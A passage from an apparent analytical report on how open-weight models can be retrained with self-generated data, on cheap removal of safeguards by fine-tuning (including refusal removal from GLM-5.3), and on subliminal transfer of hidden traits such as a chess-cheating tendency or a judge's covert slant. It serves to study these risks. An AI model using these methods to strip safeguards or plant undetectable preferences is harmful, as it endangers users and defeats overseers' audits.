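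The team used three small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered a set of prompts with the constitution in its instructions, and the small model answered the same prompts without it. GLM's answer always counted as the better one, so no judge had to compare them. The small model trained on these pairs of answers and then wrote the remaining data itself. It responded 1,000 times to each of ten requests to reflect on its own character, one of which asked for a Wikipedia-style biography, and held 2,000 conversations with itself. It was then fine-tuned again on these 12,000 transcripts.

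To measure the change, the researchers asked each model to adopt one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", and answer without revealing which it had chosen. A judge model then guessed the trait from the answer. Repeating this 25,000 times gave a ranking of about 150 traits. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the loving constitution. A page of text and some fine-tuning made the characters that three companies had given these models much more alike.

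The new characters were also fairly stable. In one test, the original model gave the first answer in a conversation and the trained model continued it. A classifier trying to recognise the intended persona scored 0.95 out of 1 for Llama and Gemma and 0.86 for Qwen. Without the transcripts that the models wrote about themselves, the scores fell to between 0.66 and 0.84.

However, much of the change was in tone. When a user asked where to buy steroids, the caring, sarcastic and poetic versions of Llama all declined, each in its own style. The malicious persona, whose constitution calls for misleading advice, did change the substance of answers, and Llama's score on a broad knowledge test fell from 67.4% to 53.9%. Maiya and colleagues report no other notable loss of ability, but Qwen dropped about seven points on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, with both benevolent personas. GLM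 was also both teacher and judge in parts of the study, which the team acknowledges could make the results circular.

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) used no larger teacher in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*. They wanted models that avoid large gambles with money or other resources, reasoning that a misaligned but cautious AI would accept a modest deal with people rather than risk rebelling. Their constitutions specify the degree of caution with a formula from economics, $u(x) = -e^{-0.01x}$, where $x$ is an amount in dollars and $u$ is how much the agent values it. An agent that follows the formula values a coin flip that pays $100 or nothing at about $38, so it should take a guaranteed $39 over the flip but turn down a guaranteed $37.

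The teacher was a frozen copy of the same model with the constitution in its instructions. The model in training never saw the constitution. It answered open-ended questions about decisions under uncertainty, and training pulled its answers towards those the frozen copy would have given:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid c, x)}\right]$$

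Here $x$ is a question, $c$ the constitution, $y$ an answer, $\pi_0$ the frozen copy and $\pi_\theta$ the model in training. The expected value reaches zero when the trained model without the constitution behaves exactly like the frozen copy with it. Nobody labels the answers, and no other model is used in this step. People supplied between 8 and 13 statements about character, and 960 questions came from an existing collection.

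Two Gemma models, with 12 and 31 billion parameters, roughly matched their teachers on multiple-choice gambles, a format not used in the training. Two Qwen models improved much less. But when the team removed the menu of options or hid the decision inside a longer task, the best of the 12 versions of each Qwen model made the right choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained directly on gambles. Picking the best of 12 makes the method look better than it is, but the result suggests that the models had learned something broader than a test format.

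Wording had a large effect. On all four models, statements of identity such as "I am risk-averse" worked better than rules for specific situations. This is some evidence that someone modifying a model can steer it by rewriting a short text, which the SAO experiments did not test. The training also had unintended effects. All four models became more inclined to prefer immediate rewards, and the largest Gemma became too cautious about gambles worth taking.

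*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) gives the clearest demonstration that training can add a preference a model didn't already have. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b was given a constitution that included two preferences it had lacked, one for six cheeses common in America over six European ones and one for America itself. When offered a choice of two companies, the original model rarely chose the American one. After training it almost always did, and one version justified its choice by citing benefits to America. Claude models wrote much of the material and judged the answers, so the pipeline wasn't self-synthetic. Later training that rewarded breaking other rules in the constitution often eroded the preference, so values that one party trains into a model may not survive further training by another.

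Researchers have also trained models on whole ethical theories. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) describes training a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model on four constitutions, including a consequentialist and a deontological one, with only 1,000 examples for each. A much larger open-weight model wrote the revised answers.

Together, these studies are good evidence that people who modify a small or medium-sized open model can give it a disposition they choose without using human labels. The result depends on the starting model, and the model's other tendencies may also change.

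### Handing the research to an agent

Someone still has to find a method that works, but models can increasingly do that too. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an experiment in which agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten faults, including deception and sycophancy, in open-weight models with two to seven billion parameters. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, wrote the code, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and received a score. The rules barred the agents from using a larger model to write the training data. Across all runs, the agents proposed 1,601 methods, 74% of which used text written by the model being trained.

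The best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) of the gap to a perfect score. They beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers on all seven faults the researchers made proposals for, though the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, so five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, plus chip rental.

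A second part of the study used a much stronger model. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some initial alignment training but not most of the company's usual process. Sonnet tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set had about 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public datasets, and closed 65% of the safety gap on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. By contrast, the alignment training of Meta's Llama 2 used more than 1.4 million human comparisons.

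This suggests that the number of examples needn't be an obstacle for small teams, but it doesn't show that a small team could have done the same. Sonnet was working with a laboratory's computers on an unreleased frontier model that already had some alignment training. Sonnet also used the same audit to choose its data as was used for the final score. The audit covered ten faults, and Chen, Wen and Kirchner caution that the finding doesn't directly apply to alignment as a whole. They also didn't test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training.

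The experiments on small open models are closer to what an outsider could copy. This kind of agent improves whatever the tests measure, so someone with a test for agreement with a party's manifesto could in principle use the agent to train a model to agree with it. Nobody in the study tried this, and a company renting out the agent might refuse the job. Building a reliable test of political agreement would probably be harder than the training.

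### Outsiders who have changed a model's politics

Outsiders have already changed the political behaviour of large open models, with varying amounts of human help. In 2025 the search company Perplexity altered DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that evaded questions on subjects sensitive to the Chinese government. Perplexity's *R1 1776* model card describes the aim as removing Chinese Communist Party censorship. Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* reports that human experts picked about 300 censored topics, and Perplexity then searched its users' questions for ones about them. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* adds that the search yielded 40,000 questions in several languages, and that Perplexity did not disclose where the training answers came from. Human annotators and model judges then checked the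 altered model on more than 1,000 examples.

Microsoft made its own version of R1 with more data and, it seems, less human writing. The model card for Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1* lists about 350,000 examples on topics with reported biases and 110,000 on safety. R1 itself generated the reasoning and answers for both sets, as Microsoft explains in the version of the card on its Azure platform. So the model wrote the material that cured its own evasions, which is close to a self-synthetic pipeline, except that the questions came from outside. On 3,300 previously blocked questions in 11 languages, the new model answered 99.3%. (The card's summary says it "blocked" that share, but the description of the measure makes clear that it means the opposite.)

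Perplexity and Microsoft mainly removed R1's tendency to avoid certain questions, and R1 had probably learned many of the relevant facts in pretraining. But any answer to a political question has some slant, so whoever supplied the new answers could also have given the model a new slant.

The team behind Thomson, from Thomson Reuters and Imperial College London, went further and trained Qwen towards a written constitution, which fourteen authors had based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They did this before adding any legal knowledge, and called the resulting version Snowdon. They first adjusted the weights directly to weaken an internal pattern that accompanied slanted answers. Then they trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. Subject experts had edited or rewritten some of the better answers by hand, and three open-weight models had rewritten others to fit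 the constitution.

On a test of geopolitically contested topics, scored by a panel of five model judges, both sizes of Snowdon gained about 75 points out of 100. Chen, Parker and colleagues stress that safety declined little, with refusals of unsafe requests falling by only 0.8 percentage points. In their broader results, however, the large model's score under adversarial testing fell from 95.9% to 78.8%, while its score for political neutrality rose from 51.5% to 85.3%. Later stages of training brought the adversarial testing score back up to 93.4% in the finished Thomson model. Someone who stopped after changing the model's politics might have unknowingly released a less safe model.

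The joint team spent several months on Snowdon, according to The Next Web's *Thomson Reuters built its own model on a Chinese open base*. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a survey of efforts to build open and independent AI, also notes the considerable effort involved, and adds that the details of how Alibaba made Qwen remain unavailable. Thomson Reuters can test what its model does now but can't find out everything that shaped it.

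These three projects needed strong open weights, models that could write good training data, and people who knew what they wanted to change. None depended on a fully self-synthetic pipeline. More people can meet these three requirements each year, so the power to reshape models is spreading. Self-judged data speeds this up a little by making the last step cheaper and more private.

### What labellers did besides label

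Training without human labellers is cheaper, but the privacy it gives developers may matter more. Hiring people to label data meant bringing in outsiders with their own opinions. Someone who read hundreds of answers might notice that the instructions were odd, or that the model had picked up a bad habit, and could complain, resign or talk to a journalist. The work also left contracts, guidelines and payment records that an investigator could later ask for. A developer who wanted labellers to give a model a hidden political slant would have had to hint at the slant to dozens of strangers, whereas a developer who uses a model as the judge only has to type it into a prompt template.

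Human labellers were a limited check on this power. OpenAI's early contractors were few and unrepresentative, and they worked to instructions. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) used ten questions about whose values the training served to examine the published documents for six families of models, including GPT, Claude, Llama and Qwen. It found that companies often left unclear who had chosen the objectives, and said little about how they selected and trained annotators or how annotators' backgrounds might affect the data. More recent documents disclosed even less about human feedback, so the public seldom heard about anything the labellers noticed.

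Many of those who modify models never had human labellers. For a hobbyist who fine-tunes a model at home, the realistic alternative to model-generated data is a dataset from the internet. Losing outside scrutiny matters most at companies that have stopped paying labellers and at organisations large enough to deploy a modified model to millions of users.

Written criteria can replace part of what the labellers provided. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), stated principles make the normative content of alignment "more auditable and revisable", which is similar to what Bai and colleagues had argued earlier. A citizen or a regulator can read the principles and object to a specific one, but only if whoever changes the model's values publishes the text actually used in training.

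A model may not match the aims in its constitution, even if the constitution is honest. Dhoot and colleagues' model developed a preference for immediate rewards that they never asked for. Khursheed and colleagues' rules told the model to avoid harm, yet two of their three versions acted harmfully somewhat more often than the original in a test that gives an AI agent the opportunity to do so. Labellers saw the model's answers as well as the instructions. Publishing a constitution doesn't reveal those answers, so someone from outside would still have to look at what the model does.

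### Asking the public to write the criteria

If a page of text can shape a model, it matters who writes it. Anthropic tried giving the public part of that job. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) compares a model trained on principles that members of the public had voted for with one trained on the company's standard constitution. In its answer on climate change, the public's model concluded from the scientific consensus that it is real, while the standard model took no position. On harmful topics, the public's model was more likely to try to prevent the harm, while the standard model tended to disengage.

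*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the voting process was majoritarian, because a principle was included if most people who voted on that statement supported it, and minority views were left out. A model trained on the result would then apply the majority's view in conversations with everyone.

*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping the disagreement in the document. Each provision would be marked as settled, contested or underdetermined, and contributors would repeatedly draft, test and revise the text, much as volunteers contribute to citizen science. The paper is about "sovereign" models, which countries or institutions build to control their own AI, and it warns that a sovereign model without a deliberate constitution may take on the norms of the big providers. The same could happen with SAO, where nobody states any values.

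The constitution behind Snowdon falls between a company document and a public one. The Thomson Reuters–Imperial Frontier AI Research Lab's *Publications* page calls it a shared public resource, open to contribution and debate, and Silverman writes in *Imperial and Thomson Reuters pioneer technical approach* that experts from several countries devised it. Fourteen people wrote it, fewer than the 40 contractors whose rankings shaped OpenAI's early models. But the fourteen are named on the document, and anyone who disagrees with them can read what they wrote.

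## How cheaply fine-tuning removes safeguards

Snowdon gave Qwen new values over several months of work, but removing a model's safeguards takes far less work. A model usually learns how to answer harmful questions during pretraining and only later learns to refuse them, so someone who wants the answers just has to weaken its tendency to refuse.

Removing safeguards by fine-tuning was already cheap in 2023. Qi, Zeng and colleagues weakened the safeguards of a commercial OpenAI model through the company's own fine-tuning service, using ten examples and spending less than $0.20. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with under $200 of computing. Both models are long out of date, but the results came two years before SAO. At Banerjee and colleagues' price of $1.30 each, ten human-made examples would have cost $13. The price of labels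 therefore can't have done much to protect safeguards, though it may have stopped people from aligning models.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., 2026) lists the easier removal of safeguards among the main drawbacks of open weights. The developer can't monitor what people do with a downloaded model, so it has to build any protection into the weights before release.

### How well built-in protection holds up

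Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to build in such protection. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that developers of these defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training in their own tests. When other people tested the defences, the best lasted only several hundred steps.

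TamperBench, first posted in February 2026, is meant to settle such disagreements by putting every model through the same tests. Tampering here means changing a model's weights or internal activity in a way that undermines its safeguards. The main comparison covers 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with up to eight billion parameters. Some are base models and some have had alignment training. Five are versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had trained to resist tampering.

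The team tried nine kinds of tampering on these models. Most imitate a malicious user, but a few imitate a developer who fine-tunes on harmless data and damages the safeguards by mistake. For each combination of model and method, software made 40 attempts with different settings, and the team kept the most harmful result. A grader scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was.

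An attempt counted only if the model's score on a test of knowledge and reasoning fell by no more than 10%. Without that limit, the worst results would include models that comply with every request but are too damaged to give useful answers.

All 21 models reached a worst-case harmfulness score above 0.74, including the five hardened ones. Hossain and colleagues conclude that current defences of this kind "largely fail" under systematic testing. Ordinary alignment training didn't protect models reliably either. Base and aligned versions seemed to differ in how well they resisted tampering, but in opposite directions for Llama 3 and Qwen 3.

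Taking the worst result from many attempts overstates what a novice would achieve on the first try. I don't think this is very reassuring, though, because attempts on small models cost little and other people can copy a successful one.

The harmfulness score is also only a proxy. It correlates moderately with three other safety tests (between 0.54 and 0.71), and a convincing answer may still be wrong.

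### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Developers can also keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the pretraining data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. These models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text. That was more than ten times better than defences added after pretraining, and the models lost none of the unrelated abilities tested.

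Filtering pretraining data works because anyone who wants to restore the missing knowledge has to find it and train the model on a lot of it. Filtering gives less protection to attitudes such as refusal. A handful of examples can teach a model to attempt whatever a user asks, even if it has read nothing about a dangerous subject and answers questions on it poorly. Most of the values discussed so far are attitudes. Leaving political argument out of the pretraining data, for example, probably wouldn't stop someone from adding a political slant later.

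Filtering has other limits. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that a user gives it in the conversation. Only the original developer can filter the data, and must do so before the most expensive stage of training. A developer who wants the model to be good at a risky skill has no reason to try.

### When a model supplies the labels

In February 2026 Microsoft researchers reported that they had weakened the safeguards of fifteen open-weight models without any labelled data. This is the most important finding about removal for self-made training data, because it shows that a judge model can replace human labels for removing safeguards as well as for adding them.

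The SimPO loss has no term for whether the winning answer is safe, so training pushes the model towards whatever the judge prefers. The written criteria in Constitutional AI and SIGMA favoured good behaviour, but a judge with different criteria can push a model towards bad behaviour without requiring any more human annotators.

Training without human input saves little money here, because removing safeguards already took so few examples. It may have a larger effect on detection. Hosts can take down a collection of harmful examples, investigators can find it, and companies that offer fine-tuning screen uploaded data for it. If a model produces the training signal itself, there may be no such collection. Nobody was screening the data of someone working alone with open weights anyway, but a rule that relies on spotting harmful datasets would become less effective.

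### GLM-5.3

The danger of cheaply removing a model's safeguards depends on what the model can do once it stops refusing. The most closely studied recent case is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI. Z.ai trained it to find security flaws by having it practise in controlled environments. The company announced the model on August 14, 2026, and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

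The journalists Baptista and Chen report that those controls included training the model to reject malicious tasks and systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Only the training is part of the weights, so people who run the model on their own machines can leave out the other controls.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government evaluation body, published its assessment on September 17. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, followed with Anthropic's on September 29. They compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, sets out the main results of both assessments:

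| Assessor | What the test counted | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Complete exploits of known flaws in a browser component (ExploitBench) | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| Anthropic | Full takeovers of a program's execution, across 100 tasks | 4% | Mythos Preview: 6% |
| CAISI | ExploitBench, taking the best of three attempts and giving partial credit | 61.1% | Best US score: 100% |
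| CAISI | ExploitGym, scored in the same way | 9.4% | Best US score: 44.4% |

On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 12% of Anthropic's attempts but scored 61.1% in CAISI's evaluation, mostly because the two scored the benchmark differently. GLM-5.3 came close to the model Anthropic compared it with, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier, but was well behind the best US results, which CAISI used for comparison. CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the US leaders overall and called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, gives a slightly longer lag.

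The two assessors also agree about the previous version, GLM-5.2, which makes the improvement in GLM-5.3 easier to believe. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated its cyber ability as similar to Claude Opus 4.6's, and both models scored zero on Anthropic's test of program takeovers.

The safeguards were weak even before anyone removed them. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got past them 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques, some of which left the weights unchanged. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. This difference partly reflects access to the weights, which some of the techniques require.

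Anthropic also removed the refusals from the weights. Vonk reports that this took about 2,200 chip-hours and cost roughly $4,400. Afterwards, the model refused between 2% and 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from over 90%, and did no worse on science questions. Anthropic estimates that an experienced team would need about 600 chip-hours, or $1,200.

Most users wouldn't have to pay even that, because modified versions were online within days of the release. Their main expense would be running the model, which needs data-centre hardware. A criminal group could rent that hardware, but someone with only a laptop couldn't run the model.

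Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells access to closed models and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. Lawfare relays a claim that leading AI companies or their allies regularly lobby for a ban on open-weight models. The claim comes from an anonymous source whom Axios described as close to the Trump administration. Anthropic's interest is a good reason to question its choice of comparisons and its statement that Z.ai released the model "without meaningful safeguards". Z.ai had added safeguards, although they were easy to defeat. CAISI's separate assessment supports the finding on capability, but the removal cost and the refusal rates are Anthropic's own figures.

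### Losing safeguards by accident

Many people who modify a model want it to write better code or work with other software, but they may damage its safeguards without meaning to or noticing. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) measured this damage in fine-tuned models already published on Hugging Face. They compared each model with the aligned model from the same family on 15 public benchmarks covering harmful requests, cyber misuse, needless refusals and general ability.

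Across eight relatives of Llama 3.2 1B, the safety score was 4.9 points lower on average. This overstates accidental loss, because the eight include the base model from before Meta's alignment training, which scored 17.5 points lower, and at least one model whose maker had removed refusals on purpose. Three models built for ordinary tasks give a better idea of what happens by accident. The table shows how their scores changed, with a minus sign meaning worse:

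| Purpose of the fine-tuning | Safety | Resistance to cyber misuse | Accepting harmless requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling software functions (APIGen-FC) | −1.1 | −4.9 | −0.9 | −8.7 |
| Calling software functions (Instruct-v2-FC) | −5.7 | +4.3 | −1.7 | −12.0 |
| Writing code | −3.1 | −2.1 | +12.6 | −12.4 |

All three became somewhat less safe, but they lost more general ability than safety. The coding model helped with harmless requests much more often, so it may simply have become less likely to refuse any request. The Qwen models showed no drop in safety on average. Their main problem was refusing more harmless requests.

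These differences are small enough to treat with caution. The model whose refusals were deliberately removed lost only 1.9 points, less than the coding model. Either its maker removed them poorly or the tests don't register the change well in such a small model. Han and Takahashi also favoured well-documented models, so undocumented ones may do worse.

In the same study, the two researchers derived a small add-on from the original aligned model and applied it to the fine-tuned versions without retraining them. It raised the Llama group's average safety score by about 8.5 points, to above the aligned model's own score. A deployer who notices the damage can therefore address it with little effort. The researchers don't claim that the add-on would withstand someone trying to defeat it, and anyone with the weights can leave it off.

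Self-synthetic fine-tuning could cause the same kind of accidental damage, but Yin and colleagues didn't test for it. Running a safety test before and after training would add little work to such a project.

### How much harm has followed

OpenAI published the most direct evidence for a less worried view in August 2025, on the day it released gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to see what a determined attacker might get out of it. It still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its high-risk threshold in both fields. The fine-tuned model might have slightly increased the biological capabilities available from open models, but it didn't substantially advance them.

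That result was a reasonable argument for releasing gpt-oss, although OpenAI was assessing its own product against its own threshold. The result is sixteen months old and is weak evidence about newer models. GLM-5.3 came close to a model that Anthropic had judged too risky for general release. Safeguards were cheap to remove in both 2025 and 2026, but by 2026 they were holding back more dangerous capabilities.

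Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, has defended open weights against these concerns. In April 2026, he argued in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that open models keep up better on benchmarks than in varied work as agents. He conceded that an open model with Mythos's abilities was a more complicated case than earlier scares. In October, after GLM-5.3 came out, he replied to its critics in *The cyber risk discourse is broken* that few serious attacks had been traced to the model.

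That is a fair challenge to predictions of immediate disaster. Anthropic ran its tests in isolated environments, against targets that existed only for the test, and real organisations have staff and monitoring systems that can interrupt an attack. Defenders can use the model too. Z.ai argues that small security teams and open-source developers should have such tools, and Fasano and colleagues accept that the model can help people secure their systems. Selected organisations using Mythos Preview had already found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

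But the weights had been public for at most about two months when Lambert wrote. Investigators often need longer than that to work out how an attack happened, and developers have no record of how their models are used on private hardware. A low count of traced attacks is therefore weak evidence about how many have occurred.

### Why new values are harder to install

These costs are for removing safeguards and don't indicate what it would cost to give a model any values one likes. Removing safeguards changes one broad habit, and one can check the result by counting refusals. Someone who wants to instill a set of values has to change how the model handles many subjects, including ones the training never covered, and keep those changes consistent with each other. They also have no equally simple count to check whether this has worked.

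The character-training experiments give some idea of how removing safeguards differs from instilling new values. Dhoot and colleagues' training had side effects, and the preference for America that Khursheed and colleagues instilled often faded. Both teams partly succeeded on modest budgets, so instilling new values needn't be expensive. But neither result can be inferred from Anthropic's $4,400 training of GLM-5.3, which made the model comply more often and otherwise changed it little.

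In 2023, ten examples were enough to remove safeguards, and people could write those by hand, so they didn't need self-made data. If self-made data greatly changes who can alter a model's values, it is more likely to do so in ambitious projects, where a modifier needs thousands of examples covering many situations and would otherwise have to pay someone to write or judge them.

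## Why reading the training data may not show what a model will learn

A modifier who has a model write thousands of training examples will probably never read most of them, and neither will the people who download the result. Someone who wants to know what the model learned can do a data audit, which means examining the training data to find out what it teaches a model and whether it is safe to use.

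An auditor can examine the content of the examples, the process that made them, or the model's behaviour. Auditing content means reading the prompts and answers or scanning them with software. Auditing the process means finding out which model wrote and judged the examples and what instructions it was given. Auditing behaviour means testing the model, preferably before and after training.

Chang and Zhu (2026) point out in *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution* that two pipelines can produce exactly the same example from different source material, so nobody can tell from the example alone which pipeline made it. When they audited their own collection of synthetic Japanese speech, they couldn't fully trace its origins, partly because they had recorded the generating models under names that could later refer to newer versions. They add that even a complete history would show only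 how an example was made, not how it affected the model.

### Volume is the smaller problem

Offenhuber notes in *Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth* (2025) that machine-labelled datasets are often too large for anyone to verify in detail. SAO's 60,000 pairs, for example, would take one person more than two years to read. An auditor could read a random sample instead. If 1% of the pairs contained something harmful, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only 0.1% did, or 60 pairs, the chance would fall to 26%.

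A model could read all the training examples, as SAO's judge already did for about a dollar of computing at the prices estimated earlier. So an auditor can handle the volume fairly cheaply if the modifier has kept the data. Examples that look harmless to any reader but still change the model are much harder to deal with.

### A preference hidden in lists of numbers

Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait from one model to another through data that has no apparent connection with the trait. Cloud and colleagues first reported it in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the main experiment with open-weight models, including Qwen 2.5 7B.

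One copy of the model, the teacher, gets a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) telling it to love a particular animal, such as wolves. It then continues lists of random three-digit numbers, and a script throws out any answer that contains anything else. A second copy, the student, trains on 10,000 of the remaining lists without seeing the instruction. Finally, the researchers ask the student about its favourite animal in 50 ways.

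Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training, and in up to 50.4% after training on 10,000 lists that contained only numbers. Someone who read every list would have found no mention of wolves.

The effect is fragile, though. The 50.4% came from the best of ten adapter sizes, and with the two smallest it fell to about 1%. When the team removed Qwen's usual system prompt for the test, the best student mentioned wolves only 12.9% of the time. Nief and colleagues also found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of an adapter. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, produced the effect with full fine-tuning, but in a much smaller model with 160 million parameters.

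*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested traits more worrying than a fondness for wolves. One teacher had learned to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on the teacher's numbers answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names and for none with male names. Another teacher cheated at a computer chess game, and its students attempted to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

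In both of those experiments, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for 32 possible next tokens, which carry far more information than the numbers alone. In a third experiment, ordinary text was enough. Students trained on a teacher's answers to unrelated requests improved at counting letters, from 27.3% correct to 59.8%. These results show that such transfer is possible, but Dubiński and colleagues don't claim to know how often it happens in normal training.

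### Why the starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains part of the effect, which Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, restate in a compact form. Suppose the teacher and student start with identical weights, and $\Delta\theta_T$ is the change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. When the student first adjusts its weights to match the teacher's outputs, its update is approximately

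$$\delta\theta_S \propto J^{\top} J\, \Delta\theta_T$$

Here $J$ describes how the model's outputs on the training prompts respond to small changes in its weights. The overlap between the teacher's change and the student's first step, $\Delta\theta_T^{\top}\,\delta\theta_S$, is proportional to $\lVert J\,\Delta\theta_T \rVert^2$, which can't be negative. The student's first step therefore never leads away from the teacher's change, and it leads partly towards it whenever that change affects the outputs, whatever the prompts are about. A student that started from different weights would have a different $J$, so its first step could lead towards the teacher's change or away from it.

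The theorem covers only one small training step, and real training takes many. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested what happens over many steps in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The student was trained only on random noise, to copy three spare outputs of the teacher that don't stand for any digit, yet it then classified 55.3% of real digits correctly. When the researchers removed the part of each update that pointed towards the trait, accuracy fell to 10.1%, about what guessing would give. So the mechanism in the theorem can last through a whole training run, at least in a toy network.

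Language models broadly fit this account. Tang and colleagues ran thousands of number-list experiments on small models. When the teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students developed a stronger preference than any student in the comparison group, and the median gain among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models had different initial weights and had seen their pretraining data in different orders, only 19% of students did, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Transfer can therefore occur without a shared starting model, but it is far weaker.

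*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers a more concrete explanation. They found that instructing the teacher to love an animal acts much like adding a fixed direction to its internal activations, similar to the directions that ICON² uses to steer answers. Training on the teacher's numbers gives the student nearly the same direction. For four of the sixteen animals they tried, including raccoons and frogs, adding the direction to Qwen didn't change its stated preference, and the student didn't pick up a preference for any of those four.

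A modifier shouldn't count on rewriting the data to remove a hidden trait. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), earlier researchers destroyed the signal by shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text. But when Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random ones that kept only the frequency of each number, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained in three small models.

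### When the teacher and student are the same model

In a self-synthetic pipeline, the teacher and student are the same model. Copying alone adds no new trait, because the teacher hasn't changed from the starting model and $\Delta\theta_T$ is therefore zero. For the model to learn a new trait, something has to make the training data differ from what it would ordinarily write. A judge can do this by selecting answers, and a modifier can do it by altering the generator or giving it a special prompt.

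Suppose a model is asked how to get from Paris to Milan, and recommends the train half the time and the plane the other half. If it trains on all of its own answers, it will keep recommending each about equally, apart from some random drift.

Now suppose it writes two answers to each question and judges which is better. A quarter of the pairs will contain two train answers, a quarter two plane answers, and half one of each. If the judge picks the train in 70% of the mixed pairs, the share of winning answers that recommend the train is

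$$0.25 + 0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.60$$

If training moves the model to that share, a second round with the same judge raises it to about 70% and a third to 78%. Every answer in the data is still sensible travel advice. An auditor could discover the slant by counting how often the answers favor trains over planes, but would first have to think of doing so.

A prompt can have a similar effect without a judge. The modifier could tell the model to favour trains while it writes the data, then leave that instruction out of the training examples. Dhoot and colleagues openly used this method to make models cautious, with a constitution as the omitted instruction. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, point out that the number-list experiment is a special case of this technique, in which the questions are unrelated to the trait.

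A judge's preference can also pass to the model being trained when the answers contain no visible trace of it. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral model write lists of numbers and a biased copy of it choose between them. Training on those choices shifted the neutral model's favourite animal towards the judge's, and in some cases a second round strengthened the shift. The method used the judge's internal probabilities rather than written verdicts like SAO's, so it shows that this transfer is possible but not how much would occur in an ordinary pipeline.

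Kim and Choi (2026) tested a set-up closer to normal practice in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*. The student model trained only on its own outputs. The judge that scored them was a copy of the student's starting model that had been given a favourite animal. Kim and Choi tried 48 combinations of model, animal and type of text, and established that the preference transferred to the student in 17 of them. The effects were small. The relative probability of the names of the two animals being compared typically changed by about 7%, often with no detectable change in which animal the student named. Judges that liked rude or harsh answers did affect the student's answers in some set-ups. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family.

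SAO gave its judge no such preference, so it could only have strengthened traits that Gemma or Llama already had. But when a model judges its own outputs, the judge and the trained model share a starting model, which hidden transfer seems to require. If someone modifying the pipeline slipped a preference into the judge's template, a reviewer would be much more likely to find it by reading the template than by reading the 60,000 pairs.

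### Narrow training, broad change

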